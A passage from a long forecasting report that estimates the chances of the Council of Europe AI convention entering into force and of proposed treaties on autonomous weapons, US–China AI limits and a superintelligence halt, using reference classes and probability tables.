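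It is hard to say what Convention 108 adds for the 27 parties that are also in the EU, since the EU's regulation covers nearly everything the convention does. The convention matters more for countries that want data to flow freely from Europe, because the EU considers whether a country has joined before approving it for such transfers. Like Montreal's trade rules, this uses market access to put pressure on countries, in this case to pass a data-protection law and set up an authority. The EU can withdraw its approval if protection declines.

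### Laws and regulators under the Malabo Convention

The African Union's Malabo Convention requires each party to pass laws on cybercrime and data protection and to create an independent data-protection authority. When the convention took effect in June 2023, 13 of its 15 parties had a general data-protection law, but Mozambique and Namibia had ratified and still had none. Around 36 African countries had such laws by then, more than twice the number that had ratified, so countries did not need to ratify the convention to pass one.

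A country can have a data-protection law without anyone enforcing it. Guinea passed its law in 2016 and Togo in 2019, but both went years without a working authority. Ghana, Mauritius and Senegal, by contrast, had authorities before the Malabo Convention required them to create one.

Some of the most active regulators are in countries outside the 15. Kenya's authority fined a school, a nightclub and a lending company in 2023, and South Africa's fined the justice ministry 5 million rand. In 2024 Nigeria's competition regulator, after a joint investigation with the data-protection authority, ordered Meta to pay $220 million. Size and money probably explain this better than treaties do, since a regulator needs staff, a budget and some independence from the government it may have to fine. A forecaster should count authorities that have decided cases, because counts of ratifications, and even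 of laws, will overstate the protection people receive.

### Sanctions and results

Of the six treaties, only Montreal and Kyoto have collective penalties, and each penalty takes away a benefit that the treaty created. The other parties can therefore apply the penalties without risking a trade war or military conflict. But a state that no longer wants the benefit has little to lose. The general finding that enforcement is associated with better results therefore fits Montreal, where the trade at stake is valuable, better than Kyoto. In the table, "sanction" means a penalty that the treaty's own bodies can impose.

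| Treaty | Monitoring body | Sanction | Times used | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Implementation Committee; the meeting of parties decides | Caution; loss of trade rights or funding | Many cautions; export limits on Russia from 1995 | Over 98% of the chemicals phased out; CFC-11 emissions back to their earlier level by 2019 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Compliance Committee | Suspension from trading; deduction from the next target | At least 6 suspensions from 12 cases; no deductions | All 36 full participants met their first targets, nine with bought or traded units |
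| Paris Agreement | Implementation and Compliance Committee | None | – | 163 of 194 parties had new plans by 9 November 2026; 154 plans imply a 6% cut by 2035 |
| Budapest Convention | Cybercrime Convention Committee | None | – | Matching laws in about two-thirds of states by 2023; evidence requests took 6–24 months in 2014 |
| Convention 108 | Consultative Committee | None; national authorities and courts act | – | Depends on national law; some changes after European court rulings |
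| Malabo Convention | African Union Commission | None; national authorities and courts act | – | 13 of 15 parties had data laws in June 2023; fewer had working regulators |

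## A forecast for the Council of Europe AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention, like the Budapest Convention and Convention 108, gives its own bodies no power to impose penalties. A Council committee drafted it between June 2022 and March 2024, ministers adopted it in May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was still not in force 27 months later, on 5 December 2026.

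### What a party would have to do

The Council of Europe's treaty text (2024) commits parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lists principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and lets each party decide how to apply them.

Articles 14 to 16 are more specific. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions and must have an authority to complain to. Parties must have measures to identify and reduce risks, including, "where appropriate", testing systems before their first use. They must also assess whether some uses need a ban or moratorium, but need not impose one. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent oversight body, which could be an existing regulator, with adequate powers, expertise and money.

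Most of these are duties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its present law is good enough can ratify without changing it. By the standards used earlier, the convention is therefore shallow for any country with modern data-protection and equality law.

### Companies, security and research

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party only to "address risks and impacts". The party can do this by applying the convention's main chapters (II to VI) to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

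Three signatories have so far declared how they will address private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the convention's main chapters to them. The European Union will do the same for companies that market or use AI systems in the EU, through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that already governs them. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures instead. It also declared that the convention will not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control.

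The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to national security, but must still respect international law there, including human rights law. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of the work of training a new model would therefore fall outside the convention until the developer released it. The text does not define "made available", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that a company uses only internally.

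The convention allows only one reservation. A federal state may limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states, as long as the central government is fully bound. If the United States used this clause, the federal government would have to tell California about the provisions that fall to the states and encourage it to act, but could not be held responsible if California did nothing.

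A conference of the parties will monitor the convention. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes. A party can leave on little more than three months' notice, about half the notice the Mine Ban Treaty requires.

### Which signatures count

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch record of 23 October 2026 lists 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). No later deposit was known as of 5 December.

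| Group | Signatories | Counts towards the five | Counts towards the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Yes | No |
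| European Union | Ratified 15 May 2026 | Yes | No |

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. All 27 EU countries are members, but none has signed separately. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) explains that the EU has exclusive power to conclude the convention because the AI Act already covers most of its subject, and that "only the Union should become a party". A Council of Europe leaflet that counts "all G7 members" among the signatories must therefore be counting France, Germany and Italy through the EU.

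This decision means that 27 of the Council's 46 members can't count toward the quota. Of the other 19, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed. If the EU doesn't get the 27 votes it wants in the conference of the parties, the Commission should propose that the EU countries join as well. But the parties will settle voting rules only after the convention takes effect, so this fallback can't help bring it into effect.

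Some websites wrongly report that the convention is already binding. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) says that the convention had passed the ratification threshold and would enter into force that November. It lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the ratifying countries, but none of them had ratified, and France hadn't signed. *Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification* claims more than 30 ratifications by early 2026, which is impossible because only the 21 signatories can ratify the convention before it takes effect.

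### Turning a ratification rate into a probability

The convention needs at least four more ratifications. Under the Poisson assumption used earlier for 108+, if λ is the number expected in some period, the chance of four or more is:

P(4 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

One ratification in 27 months implies an expected 0.89 ratifications (λ = 24/27) over the next 24 months, which gives about a 1 per cent chance of at least four more. At a rate of four per 24 months, the chance is 57 per cent. The choice of rate therefore affects the result far more than anything else in the calculation.

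The 1 per cent figure implies too much certainty, because one event is weak evidence about a rate. A uniform prior over all possible rates raises the chance of four more events to 15 per cent.

Similar treaties provide better evidence. The second Budapest protocol had two ratifications after 27 months and gained two more in the next 24. Protocol 108+ had ten at the same point and gained ten more over the same period, but many of those came from EU countries, which can't ratify the AI convention. At least 15 of the 34 states (44 per cent) that have ratified 108+ so far are outside the EU. Applying that share to the ten later ratifications gives about four per 24 months.

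The quota lowers the chances further. Fifteen of the 20 signatories that haven't ratified are Council of Europe members, so the next table assumes that three-quarters of new ratifications will come from members. The last column also allows for the waiting period. To enter into force by the end of 2028, the convention must meet both conditions by 31 August of that year, less than 21 months from now.

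| Ratifications per 24 months | Basis | Four more in 24 months | Four more, with three from members | In force by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The AI convention so far | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | Second Budapest protocol | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| 4 | 108+, outside the EU | 57% | 49% | 40% |

The record so far favours the slower of the two comparison rates. At four ratifications per 24 months, the chance of seeing no more than one by now would have been only 6 per cent, compared with 34 per cent at two per 24 months. That isn't enough to rule out the faster rate, since ratifications often start slowly, as they did for 108+.

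The earlier base rate, from five Council of Europe digital treaties with the same threshold, gave a 57 per cent chance of entry into force within four years. That is too high for a treaty with one ratification at this age. The Budapest Convention had four ratifications at the same age, and both treaties that entered into force within three years had their fifth by the 29th month.

### What the signatories are doing

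The EU's ratification took 20 months, although it needed no new law. The Commission proposed it in June 2025, and the European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026)). A government that has to legislate first will usually take longer.

The Swiss government, for example, decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and signed it the next month. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* said a draft law would go out for public consultation by the end of 2026. By October the date had slipped to spring 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After the consultation, the government must still send a bill to parliament, both chambers must pass it, and voters can demand a referendum.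 Swiss ratification before September 2028 has perhaps a 5 per cent chance.

Britain could ratify much faster, because a treaty normally needs only to lie before Parliament for 21 sitting days without a vote against it. But the government has shown no hurry. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in February 2026 when the United Kingdom would ratify, and the minister listed forums for cooperation but gave no date (Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)). Clement-Jones asked again in June and still got no date. Britain ratified the Budapest Convention ten years after it opened for signature.

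Ukraine began work on its first AI law only in June 2026, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). It could ratify the convention before finishing that law, because its declaration lets it choose other measures, but the drafting gives it a reason to wait.

Norway has not ratified the AI convention in 27 months, although it signed on the opening day and has already declared how it will treat companies. It can move faster than this. Ukrinform's *Norway ratifies Convention establishing Claims Commission for Ukraine* reports that Norway had ratified another Council of Europe treaty by June 2026, after it opened in December 2025. The difference suggests that AI is a less urgent subject for Norway. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt much of the EU's market law, so they may also be waiting to bring in the AI Act first.

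Countries hoping to join the EU may be the most likely to ratify. All five states whose ratifications brought the Budapest Convention into force were outside the EU at the time and wanted to join. Seven of the AI convention's 15 member-state signatories are official EU candidates, although Georgia has put its talks on hold. Candidates will have to adopt the AI Act before they join anyway, so ratifying requires little extra of them and shows they are willing to align with the EU.

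Moldova shows how much a country's pace of ratification can change. It signed Convention 108 in 1998 and took almost ten years to ratify it (Government of Moldova, 2026). The government file that records this, from March 2026, dealt with the 108+ protocol, which Moldova ratified in May. By July, its parliament had approved another Council of Europe convention at first reading, on co-producing television series. Moldpres' *Moldovan parliament ratifies in first reading Council of Europe convention on co-production* links that convention to a goal in the country's EU accession plan. If EU accession plans included the AI convention, several ratifications could follow within a year.

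If the slower rate is given twice the weight of the faster one, the convention has about a 20 per cent chance of entering into force by the end of 2028, with a reasonable range of 10 to 35 per cent. The chance by the end of 2027 is about 2 per cent, because all four ratifications would have to arrive by August of that year. With the same weights, the chance by the end of 2030 is 60 per cent, and 40 to 75 per cent seems a fair range.

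These forecasts should be revised quickly as states deposit new ratifications. The Council's ministers meet every May, so May 2027 is the next obvious date to watch. If no member state has ratified by that summer, the forecast for 2028 should fall below 10 per cent. Two ratifications by member states would justify raising it to about 40 per cent.

### Ratification by the United States

The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, under President Biden. Nine of the eleven earlier treaties that it signed and that needed Senate consent were still unratified after 27 months. The Kaplan-Meier estimate for those nine gives a 37 per cent chance of ratification by the end of their fifth year. The AI convention would reach that point in September 2029.

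That figure is much too high here. All three treaties that the United States ratified at that stage had the support of the president in office, and President Trump has shown no interest in this one. In the British debate of June 2026 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Lord Brooke said the Americans would rather lead the world in AI than regulate it internationally. One peer's impression is weak evidence, but it fits the US government's record since 2025.

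The convention's text would not be much of an obstacle to American ratification. A later president could declare "other appropriate measures" for companies, use the federal clause, and argue that existing law meets the rest. That might allow an executive agreement without a Senate vote, as with the mercury convention, although the duty to have an independent oversight body would be harder to meet this way. The chance of American ratification is about 1 per cent by the end of 2028 and about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the 2030 figure depends on the president who takes office in January 2029.

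### Coverage of private developers

A forecast about "private AI companies" has to define them as either companies based in a party's territory or companies that do business there, because the two definitions lead to very different answers.

The EU has declared that the convention's main chapters will apply to companies marketing AI systems in its territory, and it will be a party if the convention enters into force. The chance that the convention will fully cover at least some private developers by the end of 2028 is therefore 20 per cent, the same as for entry into force. Those developers would include the large American ones when they sell in Europe, but the AI Act already covers them there.

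Coverage would be far lower if measured by developers' home countries, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. China hasn't signed, and it could join only by invitation, with every party's consent, after the convention takes effect. If states are weighted by the computing power their companies use to train the largest models, coverage will very probably stay below 10 per cent through 2030. American ratification would raise that figure, but the increase would be nominal if the United States chose the lighter option for companies.

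Other governments seem likely to choose that option too. The British minister told the Lords that parties have "broad discretion" over implementation, including regulation sector by sector. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that a meeting on implementing the convention focused on voluntary industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards. Norway and the EU chose full application in two of the three declarations so far, but they share much of their market law and hardly count as independent cases. A reasonable guess is that about half of the next ten parties will choose full application. A party can amend its declaration at any time, so a forecaster should check the current version rather than the one made on joining.

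### Change beyond existing law

The convention is designed to change almost nothing in the EU. The EU Council's decision says the EU will implement it "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) finds that EU law already largely covers the convention's main duties. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the convention as a global baseline and the AI Act as the higher standard.

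The British government takes a similar view of its own law. The same minister said in June that the convention "does not create new human rights obligations". In a written answer in March, she said the United Kingdom already complies with its human rights obligations through laws such as the Human Rights Act (UK Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026)). Lord Clement-Jones quoted an earlier government statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification, but the government has not said which ones.

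The convention could still matter in the EU if a future majority wanted to weaken the AI Act, since EU law would have to comply with the convention. But its terms are so general that legislators could remove much of the Act before clearly breaching them, and the EU could also withdraw from the convention.

Switzerland is the best evidence that the convention can change a country's law. It has no general AI statute, and its government is drafting one to ratify the convention. The draft will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Some of this might have happened anyway, because Swiss companies that sell in the EU must follow the AI Act, and the government studied both the Act and the convention before choosing its approach. Still, the government presents the bill as implementing the convention, and work on it began before the convention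 was in force. A Swiss implementing law has roughly a 10 per cent chance of passing by the end of 2028 and a 55 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

The convention is less likely to change how governments and companies use AI than to lead to a new law. The earlier estimate gave a treaty without sanctions a 10 to 35 per cent chance of shifting the conduct it regulates by at least five percentage points within ten years. The bottom of that range fits best, because the EU accounts for most of the activity that the convention would bind and already has stricter rules. Multiplying 10 per cent by the 60 per cent chance of entry into force by 2030 gives 6 per cent. Any such shift would be hard to confirm, because researchers would have to separate the convention's effect from the AI Act's in countries that copy both.

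## A forecast for proposed treaties on autonomous weapons and frontier AI

The Council of Europe's convention has a text that governments can ratify. More ambitious proposals would limit autonomous weapons, commit the United States and China to a verified agreement, or stop work on superintelligence worldwide. No state could sign any of these as of 5 December 2026, so each forecast must start with the chance that negotiators agree on a text. Dates below without a named source are the generally published ones.

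### Autonomous weapons after the 2026 review conference

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty whose five protocols each restrict one kind of weapon. Its 128 parties last adopted a protocol in 2003, and they decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new one.

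In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states had accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Seven governments, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a protocol (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to move to negotiations, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

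The CCW works by consensus, so that majority could not decide the matter. The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, the experts, whose task had been to list elements of an instrument, will draft one in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The United States and Russia can still block a binding result at the end of 2028, when President Trump will remain in office.

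The October vote also overstates support for a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, so at least 65 of the 163 states that voted in favor have taken neither position.

Since 1995, CCW parties have adopted new rules on blinding lasers, mines and explosive remnants of war, but failed to agree on anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions. With a uniform prior, three successes in five attempts would suggest a success rate of 57 per cent. That is far too high for autonomous weapons, because both failures came after all three successes and two major powers oppose a binding text. If each power had a one in four chance of dropping its opposition by 2030, and the chances were independent, there would be a 6 per cent chance that both did. One government's change of mind would make the other's more likely, so 8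 per cent is a fair estimate for a binding protocol by the end of 2030.

A protocol that overcame this obstacle would probably enter into force and be joined by the major military powers. CCW protocols need only 20 ratifications and take effect six months later. The three adopted since 1995 entered into force within 2.6 to 3.0 years, and the United States, China and Russia eventually joined all three. But a text acceptable to all three countries would probably require little that their armies do not already do.

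### A coalition treaty outside the CCW

Supporters could instead negotiate without the opponents, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. The Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature 19 months after a disappointing CCW review conference, and the cluster munitions convention about 25 months after another. No coalition treaty followed the failure on anti-vehicle mines. Two cases in three, again with a uniform prior, give an estimated 60 per cent chance that a coalition treaty follows such a failure.

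The chance that a separate treaty opens for signature by the end of 2030 is about 25 per cent. Timing lowers it considerably, because many governments will want to see what the experts produce by late 2028, and a coalition that began work then would have a text ready between mid-2030 and early 2031. Supporters could bring the treaty into force quickly, but the three major powers would almost certainly stay out, as they have stayed out of earlier coalition bans.

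### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match almost word for word except that the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence". In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported this, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

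Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the same interview he said the agreement covered any "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would cover an attack by a single drone, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

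A verified agreement would need a text, inspectors or technical monitoring, and limits that both sides could measure. An incident channel can come years before such an agreement. The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in June 1963 and six weeks later signed a partial nuclear test ban, which needed no inspections. They did not sign limits on their arsenals until May 1972.

Formal talks on AI limits have perhaps a 20 per cent chance of beginning early enough to finish by 2030. The negotiations Nelson studied produced binding agreements a little under 60 per cent of the time, and about a quarter were still running after four years. Allowing for such delays and for the difficulty of verification, talks that begin in time might have a 35 per cent chance of success by 2030. The chance of a signed agreement by then is 0.20 × 0.35, or 7 per cent.

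### A halt and a conditional treaty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would forbid every party from developing superintelligence and create an international agency to enforce the ban.

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the agency's approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared, monitored facility within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. Only parties to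 the treaty could own chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence.

The limits on chips and training support each other. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a hidden cluster of that size would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²². Inspectors might therefore miss many small runs, but a prohibited run would be hard to hide unless its operators linked several clusters.

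The draft would also give the Security Council's five permanent members seats on the agency's 15-member council, but no veto over challenge inspections, which a simple majority could approve. That would make the treaty easier to enforce if it took effect, but it also gives those five governments a reason not to join.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold only under strict oversight, including audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

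The conditional treaty would trigger a pause based on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe a dispute over whether tests should have to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous or developers should have to prove that it is safe. With tests this uncertain, the burden of proof would often decide whether a pause happened. The proposals they reviewed also differ on thresholds, with the first set anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

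Five earlier attempts at global security treaties with inspections or monitoring are the best reference class for both proposals. Negotiators completed the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban, but not the biological weapons protocol or the fissile material treaty. Only the NPT and the test ban took less than four years of serious talks, so the estimate for finishing that quickly is 3/7, or 43 per cent. The chance that such talks begin in time seems to be about 12 per cent for the conditional treaty and 5 per cent for a halt. Multiplying these by 43 per cent gives the chance of a completed text by the end of 2030, which is about 5 per cent for the conditional treaty and 2 per cent for a halt.

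### Multiplying the links

The next table applies the chain to each proposal. The key states are the United States, China and Russia for autonomous weapons, and the United States and China for the rest. "Effect" means a change of at least five percentage points in the conduct that the treaty regulates. Brackets show ranges.

| Proposal | Open for signature by end of 2030 | In force within 5 years | Key states bound | Still bound 10 years later | Effect | Product |
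|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | 8% (3–20) | 80% (40–99) | 80% (40–99) | 93% (75–100) | 10% (5–25) | 0.5% (0.1–2) |
| Coalition treaty | 25% (10–45) | 83% (48–99) | 3% (1–10) | 62% (32–86) | 20% (10–35) | 0.1% (0–0.4) |
| US–China agreement | 7% (2–15) | 70% (40–93) | 100% | 63% (29–90) | 40% (20–60) | 1.2% (0.3–5) |
| Conditional treaty | 5% (1–12) | 63% (29–90) | 100% | 72% (47–90) | 40% (20–60) | 0.9% (0.2–4) |
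| Superintelligence halt | 2% (0.5–6) | 63% (29–90) | 100% | 72% (47–90) | 60% (35–80) | 0.5% (0.1–2) |

The ranges for the product assume that errors in the separate links are independent. Each estimate after the first column has its own reference class:

| Link | Proposal | Reference class |
|---|---|---|
| In force | CCW protocol | Three CCW protocols adopted since 1995, all in force within three years |
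| In force | Coalition treaty | Landmines, cluster munitions, arms trade and nuclear ban: four of four within five years |
| In force | US–China agreement | Eight signed American-Soviet or American-Russian nuclear agreements, six of which took effect |
| In force | Conditional treaty; halt | Six treaties with named or weighted states, four of which took effect within five years |
| Key states bound | CCW protocol | The same three protocols, which all three powers joined |
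| Key states bound | Coalition treaty | Three bans that all three powers have refused |
| Ten years | CCW protocol | The NPT and the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which none of the three has left |
| Ten years | US–China agreement | Six American-Russian agreements in force, four of which lasted ten years |
| Ten years | Coalition and conditional treaties; halt | American and Russian exits from limits on useful weapons, at 1.6% a year for each power |

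The 100 per cent figures assume that drafters would require ratification by the United States and China before the treaty could take effect. The estimates for effect start from the earlier ranges of 10 to 35 per cent without sanctions and 20 to 50 per cent with them. The estimate for a US–China agreement is 40 per cent because each side could respond to cheating by exceeding the limits too. The estimate for the halt is highest because leading developers already train models far above its threshold, so even partial compliance would change what they do. This advantage applies only if both powers join and stay in the treaty, which would be rare.

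Leaving out the great powers, the coalition treaty has a much better chance, about 3 per cent (0.25 × 0.83 × 0.95 × 0.15), of changing its own members' conduct. The 0.95 allows for a few exits, and the 0.15 reflects that most members would have no such weapons to give up.

### When the links move together

Multiplying average rates can mislead because one cause, such as a shared fear of losing control of AI, could make the two governments more likely to sign a treaty, ratify it, stay in it and comply with it.

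Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the US and Chinese governments both become seriously alarmed about AI, and a 90 per cent chance that ordinary rivalry continues. The next table gives separate estimates for an agreement between them in each situation, keeping every average the same.

| | Alarm (10%) | Rivalry (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 43% | 3% | 7% |
| In force | 90% | 68% | 70% |
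| Lasts ten years | 80% | 61% | 63% |
| Effect | 65% | 37% | 40% |
| All four | 20% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The combined chance is twice the 1.2 per cent found by multiplying the averages. More than four-fifths of it comes from the unlikely case in which the two governments are alarmed, so evidence about their fears should change the forecast more than any detail of a draft text. Doubling the estimate overstates the chance, though, because the historical rates for the later links come from agreements that governments had already signed, and so already include some of the effect of alarm.

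A factor that makes one link less likely can also make a later link more likely. The consensus rule makes a CCW protocol hard to adopt, but the great powers are likely to join one that is adopted. Using the general 28 per cent rate for participation by all three powers, instead of 80 per cent, would count their opposition twice and cut the estimate by nearly two-thirds.

### Whether AI is a special case

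Advocates and critics of AI treaties both argue that history is a poor guide, but they disagree about whether it makes success look too likely or too unlikely. The adjustments below multiply the odds of the US–China agreement (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Feature | Link affected | Multiply odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Few chip makers and large developers | Effect | 1.5 |
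| Possible shock | Signature | 1.5 |
| Shared danger | Several | Already in the alarm case |
| Military value | Signature | 0.6 |
| Hidden software progress | Effect | 0.6 |
| Rivalry | Several | Already in the reference class |

Having a small number of suppliers helped the Montreal Protocol. Computing power is similarly "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues quote from earlier research. But the advantage may not last. Bessent says China is ordering few of the American chips it may buy because it is building its own supply, although he thinks it is many years behind. If the leverage from controlling chips halves every five to ten years, 57 to 76 per cent of it would remain after four years.

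Shocks produce shallow treaties much faster than deep ones. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, a convention on reporting nuclear accidents was in force by late October. The convention that sets safety duties for nuclear power plants did not open for signature until 1994. If a severe AI accident had a 25 per cent chance of happening within the forecast period, and would triple the chance of a signed agreement, the overall chance of an agreement would be 1.5 times the chance without an accident. An accident would raise the chances of a hotline or a duty to report incidents more than those of a cap on training.

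Military value lowered the overall success rate only slightly in Scharre and Lamberth's cases, but the major powers have consistently refused bans on weapons they expect to use. AI has so many military uses that a general limit would probably meet more resistance than a ban on one type of weapon.

Software progress is a newer problem for arms control, because better algorithms can make AI more capable without more computing power, but they do not make missiles more powerful. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. If the treaty took 2.4 years to enter into force, the average for the seven arms control treaties now in force, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then permit abilities that had required about 14 times as much computing power at the start. The draft treaty would let the agency's director lower the threshold immediately, subject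 to a council vote within thirty days, and would also restrict some research. However, the agency could not begin work until the treaty was in force, and research is much easier to hide than a data centre.

These adjustments lower the simple estimate for a US–China agreement from 1.2 to 1.0 per cent. Including the correlation between links gives a result between 1 and 2 per cent. Using multipliers of 2 and 0.5 would hardly change that result, but accepting only the favourable adjustments would roughly double it, and accepting only the unfavourable ones would halve it. Leaving out one side's adjustments therefore affects the forecast more than the exact size of each multiplier does.

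### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the opposing case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China wants AI agreements because it intends to cheat and knows that the rule of law would make the United States largely obey. China is also behind in models and hardware, so it would gain from a rule that slowed everyone down. They compare the cheating they expect with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

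Their second argument is about verification. According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section that makes it. Arms control inspectors count weapons, but one AI model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein without any visible change for an inspector to find. They put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocratic states at "essentially zero", and conclude that the United States should instead deny China chips, software and talent.

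The Soviet biological weapons programme strongly supports the first argument, since it exploited a treaty's lack of inspections for 17 years. It is weaker evidence against a treaty with inspections. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other country destroy every declared missile the treaty banned, and the treaty lasted 31 years even though Russia later violated it.

Their verification argument conflicts with part of their policy. They write that computing hours are unsuitable for inspections or ceilings, but export controls depend on tracking the chips that supply those hours. They acknowledge that the present controls can be evaded. A company can hide a chip's destination behind a false customer, and a Chinese buyer can rent computing power abroad. One reply is that the United States can refuse a sale on its own, while a treaty would require inspectors inside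 China. Still, the same records of manufacture and sale would help both policies.

Treaty advocates also reject the idea that the leader gains by going as fast as possible. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers favour international agreements partly because competition could lead states to neglect safety, and because AI's harms would cross borders. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* compares the danger from a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass nuclear exchange. It would also deny chips to non-parties, so the advocates want export controls too, but they would offer the excluded states membership.

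The disagreement is largely about a state's gain from cheating, which is g in the enforcement school's inequality. If secret development brings military dominance, g is very large and no plausible inspection system will deter cheating. If secret development brings disaster to the cheater as well, g is negative once the danger is clear, and the treaty mainly has to reassure each side that the other also sees the danger. Governments can act without settling who is right, but a halt becomes likely only if leaders in both capitals come to believe that cheating would be disastrous for the cheater too. Trump's wish to protect the American lead suggests that he does not believe this now.

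### Treaty lags and AI forecasts

On 10 November 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its contributors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The table shows when the proposed treaties could take effect if they moved as fast as some of the quickest comparable cases.

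| Proposal | Favourable assumption | In force |
|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | Formal talks start in January 2027 and match New START | October 2028 |
| Coalition treaty | Matches the Mine Ban Treaty from November 2026 | September 2029 |
| Global halt | Talks start in January 2027 and match the test ban, then ratification matches the NPT | May 2031 |
| CCW protocol | Text adopted in November 2028, then the usual wait | June to November 2031 |

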